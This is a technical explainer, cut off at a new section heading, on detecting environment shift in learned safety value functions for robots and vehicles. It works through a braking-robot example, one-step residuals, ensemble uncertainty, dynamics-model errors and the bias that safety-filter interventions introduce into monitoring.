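# Detecting Environment Shift in Learned Safety Value Functions

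## What a safety value function predicts and how a changed environment makes it wrong

A safety value function gives, for each state of a machine, the smallest safety margin the machine can expect from that state onward; a negative value means failure. Engineers use these functions in robots, drones and cars to decide when an automatic safeguard should take over from the main controller. For most real machines, the function cannot be computed exactly, so a neural network usually learns an approximation from simulated or recorded runs. The approximation describes the environment of those runs. If the floor later becomes slippery, the wind picks up or somebody leaves a crate in the corridor, the network still produces plausible values, and its output does not show when they become wrong. Detecting environment shift means using data the machine collects in operation to recognize that the values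 have become wrong, early enough to act on it.

### States, margins and critics

Control engineers describe a machine by its state x, a list of numbers sufficient to predict its behaviour. A wheeled robot's state might include its position and speed, for example. At each time step the controller picks an action, such as a braking force, and the rule that turns states into actions is its policy. The state, the action and outside disturbances determine the next state, x′. A critic is a learned function that scores a state, or a state and an action together, by what will follow. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error, the score is the reward still to come.

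A safety critic predicts how close a system will come to failure. The designer first chooses a margin function ℓ(x) that is negative when the system has failed and positive when it has not. A common choice is the distance to the nearest obstacle. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) defines the safety value of a state as the minimum margin along the path that a given policy produces from that state, and the safety critic as a learned approximation of that minimum. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023), a review, uses a stricter version that assumes the best possible policy and the worst disturbances the designer allows for. A negative value then means that no policy can guarantee avoiding failure. In both versions, the value can be negative while the current margin is still well above zero, as when a drone is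 flying at a wall too fast to turn away in time.

A robot that drives straight at a wall will serve as the example throughout. Its speed is v = 2 m/s, its distance from the wall is d, and the margin is simply d. Full braking slows it at a rate μg, where μ is the friction coefficient of the floor and g = 9.81 m/s², so it needs v²/(2μg) metres to stop. The safety value under full braking is what remains of the distance:

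V = d − v²/(2μg)

On a dry floor with μ = 0.6, the robot needs 0.34 m to stop. At d = 0.8 m the value is +0.46 m, and the robot would come to rest 46 cm from the wall. On a wet floor with μ = 0.2, it needs 1.02 m. The value at the same spot is −0.22 m, and even with the brakes fully on the robot would hit the wall at 0.93 m/s. A critic trained on the dry floor gives +0.46 m in both cases, because its only inputs are distance and speed, which are the same on both floors.

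### The discounted recursion

Nobody has to wait for the end of a run to learn a minimum. The worst margin from now on is either the present margin or the worst that still lies ahead, so V(x) = min{ℓ(x), V(x′)}. As a learning rule this equation has a defect: too many functions satisfy it. A function that equals −100 m everywhere does so in any building where the real margins stay above −100 m. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, removed the defect with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

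V(x) = (1−γ)·ℓ(x) + γ·min{ℓ(x), V(x′)}

Each application of this rule shrinks the maximum difference between two candidate functions to at most γ times its previous value, so repeating it brings all candidates to a single solution. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the same rule with the signs reversed, interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues, and notes that the solution approaches the true minimum as γ approaches 1. Training moves the network's output at x towards a target, the right-hand side of the equation, computed from recorded pairs of x and x′. If the critic is meant to describe the best possible avoidance, the target contains a maximum over the next action, as in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025). The critic also learns the old environment from these pairs,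 because every x′ depends on the friction, wind and payload at the time it was recorded.

Discounting introduces an error into the safety value, and the error is always optimistic. Suppose the robot that brakes on the wet floor from 0.8 m moves in steps of 0.05 s, and the margin can go negative as if the robot could pass through the wall. The true value is −0.22 m. The recursion gives −0.15 m with γ = 0.99 and +0.27 m with γ = 0.9. The second value would pass as safe, because the discounted value here is a weighted average of the margins along the way, and the large early margins count most. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the conventional baseline raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) makes the broader criticism that some discounted formulations obtain a unique solution by changing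 what the value means. For anyone who inherits a trained critic, the final γ and the length of the time step are worth checking first, since a low γ makes the critic too optimistic even before the environment changes.

### Critics that predict a probability of failure

Some safety critics estimate how likely failure is and say nothing about the margin. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one on a bare label I(s), which is 1 if the state s is a failure (the robot has fallen, the hand has dropped the object) and 0 otherwise. Their recursion is

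Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1−I(s))·γ·E[Q(s′,a′)]

where a is the action, E the average over what may follow, and s′ and a′ the next state and action. The policy may then choose only among actions whose Q stays below a threshold ε. The appeal is that nobody has to write down a margin function, which is hard for a task like turning an object in a robot hand.

Strictly speaking, Q is a discounted probability, and the discount can affect its value as much as the probability does. The braking robot on the wet floor is certain to hit the wall after 11 steps of 0.05 s, but with γ = 0.9 the critic's correct output is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. A threshold ε can therefore be interpreted only if γ is known.

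Hsu and colleagues also point out that a yes-or-no label gives a sparse training signal, so learning is slow and the algorithm learns only from actual failures, whereas with a margin it also learns from near misses. Margins make monitoring easier too, because a predicted margin in metres can be compared on every run with the distance the robot actually keeps. Showing that a predicted failure rate of one in a thousand is wrong takes thousands of runs, including some failures.

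### The safety filter and its backup policy

A safety critic affects the system only through a safety filter, which replaces the main controller's action when the critic's estimate crosses a limit. In the simplest design, the switching filter, the main controller proposes an action at each time step, the filter predicts the next state under that action, and the critic estimates that state's value. If the value is above the limit, usually zero, the filter allows the action; otherwise, the backup policy takes over. Other filters, including those built on control barrier functions, look for the permitted action closest to the proposed one, which avoids abrupt switching back and forth near the boundary.

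The backup policy is the controller meant to avoid failure. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines it by two requirements. First, the policy must keep the system within some set of harmless states, such as standing still at a distance from the wall, once the system is there. Second, it must bring the system to that set from a surrounding region within a fixed time, without passing through failure. For the robot, full braking meets both requirements.

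The guarantee rests on an argument by induction. If the value at the next state is not negative, some action there keeps the value from becoming negative at the state after it, and so on for as long as the machine runs. Each step requires the value function to be right, the dynamics to be the assumed ones and the disturbances to stay within the assumed bounds. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat every safety guarantee as conditional on a stated set of operating conditions, and they add that filters with neural critics have no guarantee at all. Approximation error alone can invalidate the argument. Tabbara and colleagues stress that a network's value for a state may exceed what the learned backup policy achieves from that state, so they place a statistical correction between the critic and the switch.

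With a limit of zero and the robot moving at 2 m/s, the filter starts braking 0.34 m from the wall on both the dry and the wet floor. On the wet floor, the robot hits the wall at 1.63 m/s. Every distance between 0.34 m and 1.02 m is now a false safe state at this speed, meaning that the critic labels it safe but failure can no longer be ruled out. This band is 0.17·v² metres wide at a speed of v m/s, which is 68 cm at 2 m/s and 17 cm at 1 m/s. Because the band is narrow at low speeds, a slow robot may work on the wet floor for weeks without anyone noticing a fault.

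*When World Models Lie* (2026) documents the same kind of failure in a simulated manipulation task with a vase. The critic worked inside a world model, a network that predicts future observations, trained on 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of them failures. Errors in the world model shifted the critic's boundary between safe and unsafe, and the filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. These errors were present before any deliberate change to the environment, so a late intervention doesn't prove that the environment has shifted. A monitor also needs a measure of the critic's initial error.

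### Kinds of environment shift

An environment shift is a change, after training, in the dynamics, disturbances, hazards or observations. In each row of the table, the robot's inputs are 0.8 m and 2 m/s, and the critic outputs +0.46 m.

| What changes | In the braking example | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Water lowers μ from 0.6 to 0.2 | −0.22 m |
| Disturbances | A vehicle behind pushes the robot on at 4 m/s² | −0.26 m |
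| Hazards | A crate 0.5 m deep, missing from the map, stands against the wall | −0.04 m |
| Observations | The range sensor reads 0.5 m too far, so the wall is really 0.3 m away | −0.04 m |

The border between dynamics and disturbances is partly a modelling decision. Hsu and colleagues count wind, motor wear and modelling error as disturbances, which cause problems when they leave the range the designer assumed. Hazards enter through the margin function. When they change, the machine behaves as before but must avoid different places. *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) tests algorithms that repair the value function during operation, using ground vehicles and quadcopters that face unforeseen obstacles and unmodelled wind. A change in the observations, through sensor noise, occlusion or a camera knocked out of line, alters which real state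 lies behind a given reading without making any real state more dangerous. Because the critic receives only the reading, the effect on the filter is the same as for the other changes.

The speed of the change also matters. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) studied sudden reversals of wind, the release of a swinging load, and a new road surface. In its quadrotor simulation with wind reversals and an unknown payload, the adaptive and robust filters used for comparison reached the goal safely in 0 to 88% of runs, depending on the method. An abrupt change can also make a collision unavoidable. If the floor becomes wet when the robot is already 0.8 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, it will hit the wall even with a perfect critic that instantly knows the new friction. *LBA-CBF* has to exclude such cases by assumption when it proves safety for constraints that an action affects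 only after several steps. Detecting the change protects the robot on its next approach to the wall, but protects it on the current approach only if it is still more than 1.02 m away.

Gradual changes, such as motor or tyre wear, leave more time to respond but are very hard to detect at first. When μ falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the stopping distance at 2 m/s grows by 7 cm, but when it falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the distance grows by 34 cm. If the floor's friction falls steadily, most of the critic's error therefore appears late.

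Finally, changes differ in their effect on safety, which determines how urgent an alarm is. A safety-reducing change makes some previously safe states unsafe, while a safety-increasing change only adds safe states. Many real changes make some states safe and others unsafe, such as moving a crate from one side of a corridor to the other. These count as safety-reducing because a single newly unsafe region is enough for an accident.

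### Why the direction of the shift matters

Suppose the critic learned on the wet floor and the floor then dries. The filter still brakes at 1.02 m, although 0.34 m would be enough, so the robot stops 68 cm from the wall. It never fails, but it also can't complete a task such as picking up a parcel at the foot of the wall. Every state that the old critic classifies as safe is still safe, so the induction still holds and only performance suffers. After a safety-reducing change, however, the old safe set contains states from which no action can prevent failure, and the induction breaks down at the first such state the robot enters.

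AL-Sunni and colleagues formalize this asymmetry. Let H_old(u) be the value of the filter's safety condition for an action u under the model in use, and H_true(u) its value under the real dynamics. An action is acceptable if H is not negative. If H_old(u) ≤ H_true(u) for every available action, then any action that is acceptable under the model is also acceptable in reality, even if the model is inaccurate.

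An experiment by Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, shows why the words "for every available action" matter. Their critic for a car near the limit of its tyre grip takes the friction coefficient as an input, so they could deliberately give it a wrong value. They simulated 81 combinations of true and assumed friction, with 30 runs each, and counted the runs in which the car left its corridor. At a true friction of 0.72, the car left the corridor in 73% of runs when the assumed friction was 0.92 and in 17% when it was 0.52. Overestimating friction was worse, as expected, though 17% is still far from zero. At a true friction of 0.92, the asymmetry almost disappeared. An error of 0.20 led to violations in 40% of runs when friction was underestimated and 43% when it was overestimated, and an error of 0.30 led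 to violations in about 90% of runs in both cases.

A filter that assumes too much grip intervenes too little, while one that assumes too little intervenes in up to 92% of time steps, and its cautious commands can themselves carry the car out of the corridor. Sahin and colleagues do not trace the mechanism further, but a likely one is that a steering command sized for a slippery road turns a car with good grip more sharply than intended. Although more grip enlarges the set of states from which some action could save the car, the filter is working from the wrong model and may pick a different action. This problem does not arise when braking in a straight line, because braking harder than expected only stops the robot sooner.

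In the simulation, containment held when the assumed friction was too high or too low by up to roughly 0.10. On a full-size car, on a surface with friction 0.92, it held for every assumed value tested, from 0.80 to 1.00. On 11 unfamiliar tracks, a variant that always took the worst value within 10% of the assumed friction had no violations and was only slightly slower, averaging 12.66 m/s against 13.07 m/s without the extra caution.

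A monitor that checks only for optimistic errors is therefore defensible for systems like the braking robot, where caution means doing less, which is always safe. For a car in a bend, or any machine whose backup policy has to steer, balance or push back, a large pessimistic error is also a safety problem, so the monitor has to check for both kinds of error.

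## Choosing a signal that shows the critic is wrong

No instrument on a machine measures the true safety value, so a monitor has to watch another quantity that changes when the critic's values become wrong. The choice of quantity limits which shifts the monitor can detect, because no statistical test can detect a shift that leaves that quantity unchanged.

| Signal | What the monitor compares | Earliest reading | What it misses |
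|---|---|---|---|
| One-step residual | The critic's prediction for an action and its value for the state that followed | After one time step | Shifts that the current action does not exercise; constant sensor errors |
| Observed failures or margins | The predicted and the actual outcome of a run | At the end of a run | Failures that the filter prevented |
| Dynamics-model error | Predicted and measured states | After one step or a short window | Unexercised shifts; whether the change is dangerous |
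| Ensemble disagreement | The outputs of several critics for one input | Immediately | Wrong values for familiar inputs |
| Distribution of states or scores | Recent and reference inputs or outputs | After a window of samples | New consequences of familiar states |

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) monitors the reward instead, which carries little information about safety unless the reward penalizes near misses.

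### The one-step residual

The recursion that trains a safety critic also provides a check on it. Let Q(x,a) be the safety value of taking action a in state x and avoiding failure as well as possible afterwards. It obeys the same discounted rule as V(x), with Q(x,a) on the left-hand side and V(x′) as the largest Q(x′,a′) over the next actions a′. One time step later the machine has measured both ℓ(x) and x′, so the monitor can evaluate the right-hand side and subtract it from the prediction:

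r = Q(x,a) − (1−γ)·ℓ(x) − γ·min{ℓ(x), V(x′)}

Suppose Q satisfies the rule exactly in the training environment, where action a would have led from x to a state x̂′. Substituting that into the residual cancels the first margin term and leaves

r = γ·(min{ℓ(x), V(x̂′)} − min{ℓ(x), V(x′)})

The residual is thus the critic's value for the state that should have followed minus its value for the state that did follow, apart from the cap at ℓ(x) and the factor γ. It is positive when the step turned out less safe than predicted. A trained network satisfies the rule only approximately, and sensors add noise, so even when the environment has not shifted, the residual scatters around a mean that is rarely zero and varies with x and a. Reference data are needed to establish which residuals are normal.

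For a critic that predicts the probability of failure, a high value is bad, so the subtraction is reversed: r = I(s) + (1−I(s))·γ·Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a). If the designer trained the critic against the worst allowed disturbance, ordinary steps go better than predicted and the residual is usually negative. A clearly positive residual suggests that the disturbance has left its assumed range, though approximation error can have the same effect.

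The action a must be the one the machine executed, which differs from the main controller's proposal whenever the filter intervened. If the critic evaluates a particular backup policy, a′ must be that policy's action at x′, even if the main controller does something else. Getting either action wrong is an easy coding mistake, and it makes the signal depend on the controller's behaviour as well as the environment.

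Suppose the robot from the braking example is moving at 2 m/s and brakes fully for one 0.1 s step, with γ close enough to 1 that discounting is negligible. On the dry floor it slows to 1.41 m/s and covers 0.171 m, and the critic's value stays the same because it already assumes full braking. On the wet floor it slows only to 1.80 m/s and covers 0.190 m. The critic's value falls by 0.127 m, from d − 0.340 m to d − 0.467 m, although the critic predicted no drop.

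Under full braking, the residual equals the distance covered in the step times (1 − μ_new/μ_old), which here is 0.190 m × 2/3. If the robot brakes to a standstill, it covers 1.02 m and the residuals add up to 0.68 m. This sum equals the critic's whole error at the start, the difference between its value of +0.46 m and the true value of −0.22 m. A single residual shows only part of the error because the old critic also supplies the value of the state reached, which is too optimistic as well.

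Ordinary sensors should be accurate enough to detect a residual of this size. At 2 m/s, a speed error of 0.05 m/s changes the critic's value by 0.017 m, far less than the 0.127 m residual. But at 0.5 m/s, a full braking step on the wet floor gives a residual of only 0.027 m.

### Bad actions and changed environments

Many safety critics take only the state as input. The obvious residual for them is V(x) − min{ℓ(x), V(x′)}, the fall in value over one step, but it mixes two things. With γ at 1, adding and subtracting Q(x,a) gives

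V(x) − min{ℓ(x), V(x′)} = [V(x) − Q(x,a)] + [Q(x,a) − min{ℓ(x), V(x′)}]

The first bracket is the safety given up by choosing a instead of the safest action. It is never negative and is unrelated to any shift. The second bracket is the state-action residual. In the robot example, the first bracket is so much larger than the second that it hides it.

| One step of 0.1 s from 2 m/s | Fall in V(x) | State-action residual |
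|---|---|---|
| Dry floor, full braking | 0 m | 0 m |
| Dry floor, half braking | 0.093 m | 0 m |
| Dry floor, cruising | 0.200 m | 0 m |
| Wet floor, full braking | 0.127 m | 0.127 m |
| Wet floor, half braking | 0.127 m | 0.034 m |
| Wet floor, cruising | 0.200 m | 0 m |

If the threshold on the fall in V(x) were low enough to catch braking on a wet floor, it would also raise an alarm every time the robot drove normally towards the wall.

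Published methods have interpreted this quantity differently. *To Err is Robotic* (2024) compares a state-only value with its one-step target and treats an overestimate as a sign that the robot's current strategy, such as its way of grasping a handle, is a poor one. *DeepADMR* (2023), an anomaly detector for routing in mobile networks, computes the error of a value network during operation and treats a large error as a sign that the next state or the reward differs from training. Each interpretation is reasonable when the other cause is unlikely. Neither is safe to assume on a robot whose main controller is still learning or drives fast.

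Hussein, Keshk and Hussein (2024), in *Non-stationarity Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning via Value Function Monitoring*, track the distribution of changes in V or Q over time and use a statistical hypothesis test to decide whether it has shifted. The method needs no model of the dynamics, which reduces the computation required. In three standard reinforcement-learning environments, it detected changes in the dynamics that the experimenters introduced at different sizes and speeds. The changes in value also identified which environment the agent was in with up to 88% accuracy.

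These critics estimated reward, not safety, and the 88% measures recognition of an environment, not the speed of an alarm. The first bracket is also a problem. If a new delivery schedule makes the robot cruise for 80% of its steps instead of 60%, the distribution of ΔV changes although the floor has not. Using ΔQ does not solve this by itself, because two successive cruising steps also lower Q by 0.20 m. Subtracting the prediction made for each action removes the effect of that action. *Testing stationarity and change point detection in reinforcement learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests the optimal Q-function itself for stationarity. The test works on historical data, so it suits a review of old logs better than an alarm on a moving machine.

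A team with a state-only critic and a dynamics model f̂ can still separate the two causes by comparing V(f̂(x,a)) with V(x′). *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) plots both quantities for a simulated four-legged robot. The critic predicts whether the robot will avoid a terminal failure, such as a fall, over the next steps. The state-only version looks ahead with the simulator's nominal dynamics, while the state-action version learns the effect of the action from recorded transitions. The critics trained on flat ground, and the comparison used uneven ground and stronger pushes.

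Around time steps 175 to 190 of one run, the nominal model predicted that the safety score would drop to about 0.5, but the score of the state that followed stayed close to 1, so the filter corrected the robot's actions unnecessarily. The residual here is about −0.5, meaning the state was safer than predicted, and the error lies in the simulator's dynamics, not necessarily in the critic. Over five training seeds, the state-action version kept the robot upright more often under pushes and changed terrain. The state-only version did better under frequent action noise, which Ju and colleagues attribute to the state-action critic's direct dependence on the action. They compared filters and did not build a monitor, but the result supports computing the residual from a state-action critic where one exists. With a state-only critic and a model, the reference data must come from the real machine,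 or the model's errors will look like an environment shift.

### Shifts that leave no residual

In the table above, cruising on the wet floor gives a residual of zero. Gentle braking does too, because any deceleration below 1.96 m/s², a third of what the dry floor allows, works equally well on both floors. The residual reveals the water only when the commanded motion needs more grip than the wet floor provides. A disturbance can be easier to detect. A vehicle pushing from behind at 4 m/s² produces a residual of 0.13 m under full braking and 0.17 m under cruising, as long as the motor does not compensate.

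*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) builds this dependence into its change-detection tasks. Each task has an original and a changed environment, whose dynamics begin to differ when a condition on the state and action, called a guard, is met. The change time is the first step at which the observations so far would have been impossible in the original. This is fair for scoring a detector, but an operator cares about the delay from when the floor got wet. If the floor got wet on Monday and the robot first brakes hard on Thursday, no test on the residual can detect the change before Thursday.

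A robot can shorten the wait with a test manoeuvre. If it brakes fully for 0.1 s at the start of each approach, 3 m from the wall, it gets a residual of 0.127 m on the wet floor while it still has plenty of room to stop. The test briefly slows the robot. A test manoeuvre needs more thought for machines whose backup policy is itself risky, such as a drone that has to swerve.

Saturated values can spoil even this test. Some designers limit the critic's output so that training concentrates on the region near failure. If the output cannot exceed +1 m, the critic gives +1 m before and after the test at 3 m, and the residual is zero. The test must then be run close enough to the wall for the output to vary, but no closer than is safe on the wet floor. Probabilities saturate in a similar way. A rise in predicted risk from 0.0009 to 0.0067 is a tiny difference, although the risk has grown more than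 sevenfold. On the log-odds scale, the same rise is from −7 to −5. A monitor can compute residuals on that scale if it also computes the reference data on it.

The minimum in the recursion can also mask changes in the dynamics. When the robot reverses away from the wall, its current margin is the smallest it will have, so min{ℓ(x), V(x′)} equals ℓ(x) whatever the exact value of V(x′). The residual then carries no information about the dynamics, and counting these steps as evidence that nothing has changed would make the monitor overconfident.

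Hazards that no sensor detects are worse because no manoeuvre reveals them. If an unmapped crate stands against the wall, the robot still moves as predicted and the margins from the map still match the critic's predictions, so the residual stays at zero until contact. A range sensor that reads 0.5 m too far has the same effect because the error is the same before and after each step and cancels in the difference. A second source of information can help, such as a bumper, a camera that checks the map, or a wheel-odometry estimate that starts from a known position. Retraining the critic or using a more sensitive test would not.

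Finally, the residual tests only the states and actions that occur. A robot that works in one aisle provides no evidence about the floor in the next. It helps to record residuals with location, speed and braking force, so that an operator can see which parts of the critic recent data have tested.

### Errors of a dynamics model

A dynamics model predicts the next state, and its prediction error does not involve the critic. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) used such errors to decide when a robot should start retraining. Its system, built on the learning algorithm DreamerV3, predicts the next 15 steps with a world model and later averages the absolute errors over those steps and all observed variables. It does the same for the reward. A value more than three standard deviations from the rolling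 mean of either signal counts as a change.

In simulation, the system detected a halved gear ratio in one joint of a two-legged walker and a cut to a third of the original speed in three actuators on a four-legged robot. It began to retrain in both cases. It also detected the move from simulation to a real one-tenth-scale model car, where the observation error jumped immediately.

The next experiment matters most for the braking robot. Domberg and Schildbach pulled socks over the car's rear wheels to reduce their grip. A loss of friction on a real vehicle is close to the textbook case of a safety-reducing change. The reward fell by about 20% and the car sometimes spun in corners, but the average observation error hardly changed; only its standard deviation rose. The error for angular velocity did show a clear peak, but averaging it with the errors for the other variables hid it.

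One remedy is to monitor each variable separately. Another is to weight the errors by their importance for safety, which the critic's residual already does. For small errors and γ near 1, the residual is roughly the predicted state minus the measured state, multiplied by the slope of the value function. In the wet braking step, the dry-floor model gets the position wrong by 0.020 m and the speed by 0.39 m/s. The position error contributes 0.020 m and the speed error 0.107 m to the 0.127 m residual. An error in a variable that doesn't affect the distance to the wall would contribute nothing.

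The weighting also preserves the sign. An average of absolute errors is just as large when a floor becomes grippier as when it becomes slippery, so it cannot separate a safety-reducing change from a harmless one. However, saturated values cannot hide a model error, because it does not pass through the critic. The brake test at 3 m therefore works even if the critic gives +1 m throughout. A monitor that has a model should keep both signals. A longer prediction window increases the delay. At the car's 20 steps per second, 15 steps take 0.75 s, and the robot in the braking example, moving at 2 m/s, would travel 1.5 m in that time before it began to brake.

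### Disagreement and unfamiliar inputs

An ensemble is a group of critics trained for the same task from different random initial weights. They tend to agree where training data were plentiful and often disagree where data were scarce. The spread of their outputs is available before the machine acts, earlier than any residual.

However, the spread measures whether an input is familiar, and a familiar input can have new consequences. On the wet floor, at 0.8 m and 2 m/s, every member of an ensemble trained on the dry floor would give roughly +0.46 m, so they would agree on a wrong value. The filter brakes at 0.34 m, and 0.1 s later the robot is 0.15 m from the wall, moving at 1.80 m/s. Full braking from 0.34 m would never have produced that state on the dry floor. If training contained few such states, the ensemble may now disagree, but the robot needs another 0.83 m to stop.

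In the bachelor's thesis *Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks*, Stan (2025) tested a measure of spread that takes less compute and uses a single network. The network predicts several quantiles of the future reward, and the signal is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Stan trained the network to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a cart, ran 100 episodes at each of several other lengths, and averaged the spread over the second half of each episode. Stan counted a change when the spread was more than 0.01 above its value at the original length.

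| Pole length | Mean spread | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.599 | Change |
| 0.45 | 0.186 | No change |
| 0.50 (training) | 0.185 | Baseline |
| 0.55 | 0.185 | No change |
| 1.00 | 2.180 | Change |
| 2.00 | 2.637 | Change |
| 10.00 | 1.449 | Change |
| 20.00 | 1.034 | Change |

The test missed both 10% changes, but neither impaired the balancing, so the misses were harmless for this task. At a pole length of 0.10, it raised an alarm even though the controller still completed every episode. The spread fell again beyond a length of 2, and a pole of length 20 produced a smaller spread than one of length 1, so the size of the spread does not reliably indicate the size of the shift. Stan used one deterministic simulation and chose the threshold of 0.01 without stating a false-alarm rate. In an environment with randomness, future rewards are spread out even before anything changes, so it would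 be harder to distinguish that spread from the spread caused by a shift.

*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) reports the best measurements on an actual safety critic. Its critic predicts the probability of a future violation and, in the same forward pass, estimates how much evidence supports that prediction. It outputs four numbers, m, ν, α and β. The predicted risk is the sigmoid of m, and the uncertainty is β/(ν(α−1)), which grows when the evidence ν is small. A recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold. The thresholds came from 50 successful and 50 failed runs and then stayed fixed.

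They compared it with an ordinary critic that outputs only a risk, and with an ensemble, in two simulated manipulation tasks and on a real arm that plugs in a USB connector. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of unsafe runs flagged and the share of safe runs not flagged, so guessing gives 0.50. Each cell shows the score without shift, then the score with shift.

| Task | Ordinary critic | Ensemble | SEVI | Unsafe runs SEVI caught under shift |
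|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling a block from a stack | 0.85 → 0.66 | 0.90 → 0.74 | 0.93 → 0.80 | 73% |
| Moving a nut to a peg | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.64 → 0.59 | 0.75 → 0.65 | 48% |
| Inserting a USB connector | 0.70 → 0.58 | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.84 → 0.74 | 57% |

Without its uncertainty estimate, SEVI did about as badly under shift as the ordinary critic (0.66, 0.46 and 0.59), so the estimate accounts for the gain. SEVI was also faster than the ensemble, taking 2.6 ms per prediction on the real arm compared with 8.2 ms. But on two of the three tasks it still missed about half of the unsafe runs after conditions changed, so it is not reliable enough to be the only monitor.

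The kind of shift matters even more here than the percentages. Shithil and Liu changed the scene's appearance and the task's arrangement in simulation, and added distractor objects and moved cables on the real arm. These changes alter the critic's input, so a measure of familiarity ought to detect them. Shithil and Liu did not test a slippery gripper or a heavier part that looks the same. The results therefore support evidential uncertainty as a signal of changed observations, but leave open whether it also detects changed dynamics.

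Comparing the recent distribution of states, or of the critic's scores, with the reference data has a similar weakness and usually takes longer, since a two-sample test needs a batch of recent values. It also raises alarms for harmless changes, such as a new delivery route. *S-TRIGGER* (2019) rejected the state distribution as a trigger for retraining an image model because a familiar kind of obstacle in a new place shifts the distribution, even though the model can still reconstruct its images and needs no update. For a safety critic, that alarm would also be needless if the obstacle's position is among the critic's inputs. But if the critic learned a fixed layout, the moved obstacle is a safety-reducing change, and a reconstruction error that stays low would not reveal it.

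Some systems combine several signals into one number. In *Uncertainty-Aware Zero-Touch Drift Management for Trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G Networks*, Ameur, Brik and Ksentini add three equally weighted scores: the distance of performance figures from their reference values, the change in the distribution of states and actions, and an evidential uncertainty. To save processing time, they compute the uncertainty only periodically or when one of the other scores crosses its threshold. In a simulated task of dividing up a mobile network's capacity, detection accuracy was up to 23.4% higher than with earlier methods. A network operator mainly wants to know that something has drifted, but for a safety critic, a single sum could hide a strong reaction in one variable, as the average did with the socks. Separate signals also help the operator find the cause. A residual without unfamiliar inputs suggests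 that the dynamics have changed, while unfamiliar inputs without a residual suggest a change in the sensors or the scene.

### Failures that the filter prevents

The most direct check on a critic is to compare its predictions with what happened, but this doesn't clearly reveal excess optimism, which is the dangerous error. A critic that assumes the best possible avoidance predicts the largest margin that any policy could keep. If the machine keeps a larger margin than predicted, the critic was too pessimistic. A smaller margin could mean that the critic was too optimistic, or only that the main controller drove closer than it had to.

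The safety filter adds a further problem, because its interventions can prevent the failures that would show whether the critic was right. Medical statisticians know this problem well. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a warning system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. When it reports a high risk, clinicians give antibiotics sooner, and if no shock occurs, nobody can tell whether the prediction was right. Monitoring only the untreated patients doesn't solve this, because they are mostly low-risk and the selection changes as clinicians' trust in the system changes.

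Feng and colleagues prove that a monitor can keep its rate of false alarms under control using only untreated patients, under two conditions. First, it must track the outcome at each level of predicted risk, not an overall error rate. Second, either the decision to treat must be independent of how the patient would have done untreated, once the prediction is known, or the bias from selecting untreated patients must stay constant over time at each level of risk, so that it cancels when the monitor compares present outcomes with past ones. Finding a real change still requires untreated patients at the risk levels where it occurs, and in their simulations excessive trust in the model could delay detection. On hospital records of nausea after surgery, their method raised an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic for a risk calculator that nobody had updated, while a continually retrained version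 stayed accurate.

A safety filter plays the clinician's role. At a single time step, the first assumption holds almost by design because the filter decides using only the critic's output. But the filter always intervenes beyond the limit, so there are no untreated cases there. If the critic was trained on a wet floor and the floor then dries, the runs contain no evidence that the robot could have braked later.

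The assumption fails over a whole run because the filter keeps making decisions and interrupts the runs that are going wrong. Suppose the critic predicts that 1% of approaches would end in failure without the filter, and a shift has raised the true figure to 10%. Of the 100 approaches in every 1,000 that would now fail, the filter interrupts 95, along with 45 harmless ones. The remaining 860 contain 5 failures, or 0.6%, so the critic looks slightly too cautious even though it underestimates the true rate by a factor of ten. The second assumption does not fix the comparison either, because the shift changes the bias. Before the shift, the same filter would have left a failure rate of 0.05% against a true 1%, a bias of about 1 percentage point. Afterwards the bias is more than 9 points. Interventions have also risen, from about 55 to 140 per 1,000 approaches. Their number is worth recording,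 although a more aggressive main controller would raise it too.

Pirracchio and Xia (2023), *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated six monitoring procedures, which combined three monitoring criteria with two data sources, and found that they behaved quite differently. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that subgroup monitoring with causal reasoning requires the effect of the model's interventions to be identifiable from the data. In medicine, researchers can sometimes make the effect identifiable by assigning treatment at random. The equivalent for a robot is to switch off its safety filter at random, which is acceptable only in a test area with soft obstacles.

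For a robot, it is usually better to monitor a critic that predicts the margin under the backup policy. Feng and colleagues note that their results extend to models that predict the outcome under a particular treatment, and for a safety filter the treatment is the backup policy. The critic's prediction can therefore be tested when the filter intervenes. Suppose the filter starts to brake at a value of +0.80 m instead of zero, 1.14 m from the wall, and the robot brakes to a standstill. The critic predicts that 0.80 m will remain. On the wet floor only 0.12 m remains, so the monitor measures the full error of 0.68 m without a collision. This works only if the backup policy runs to completion. Many filters return control after a step or two, which leaves the monitor with only the one-step residual, computed with the action the machine actually executed.

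## Running a control chart on the critic's errors

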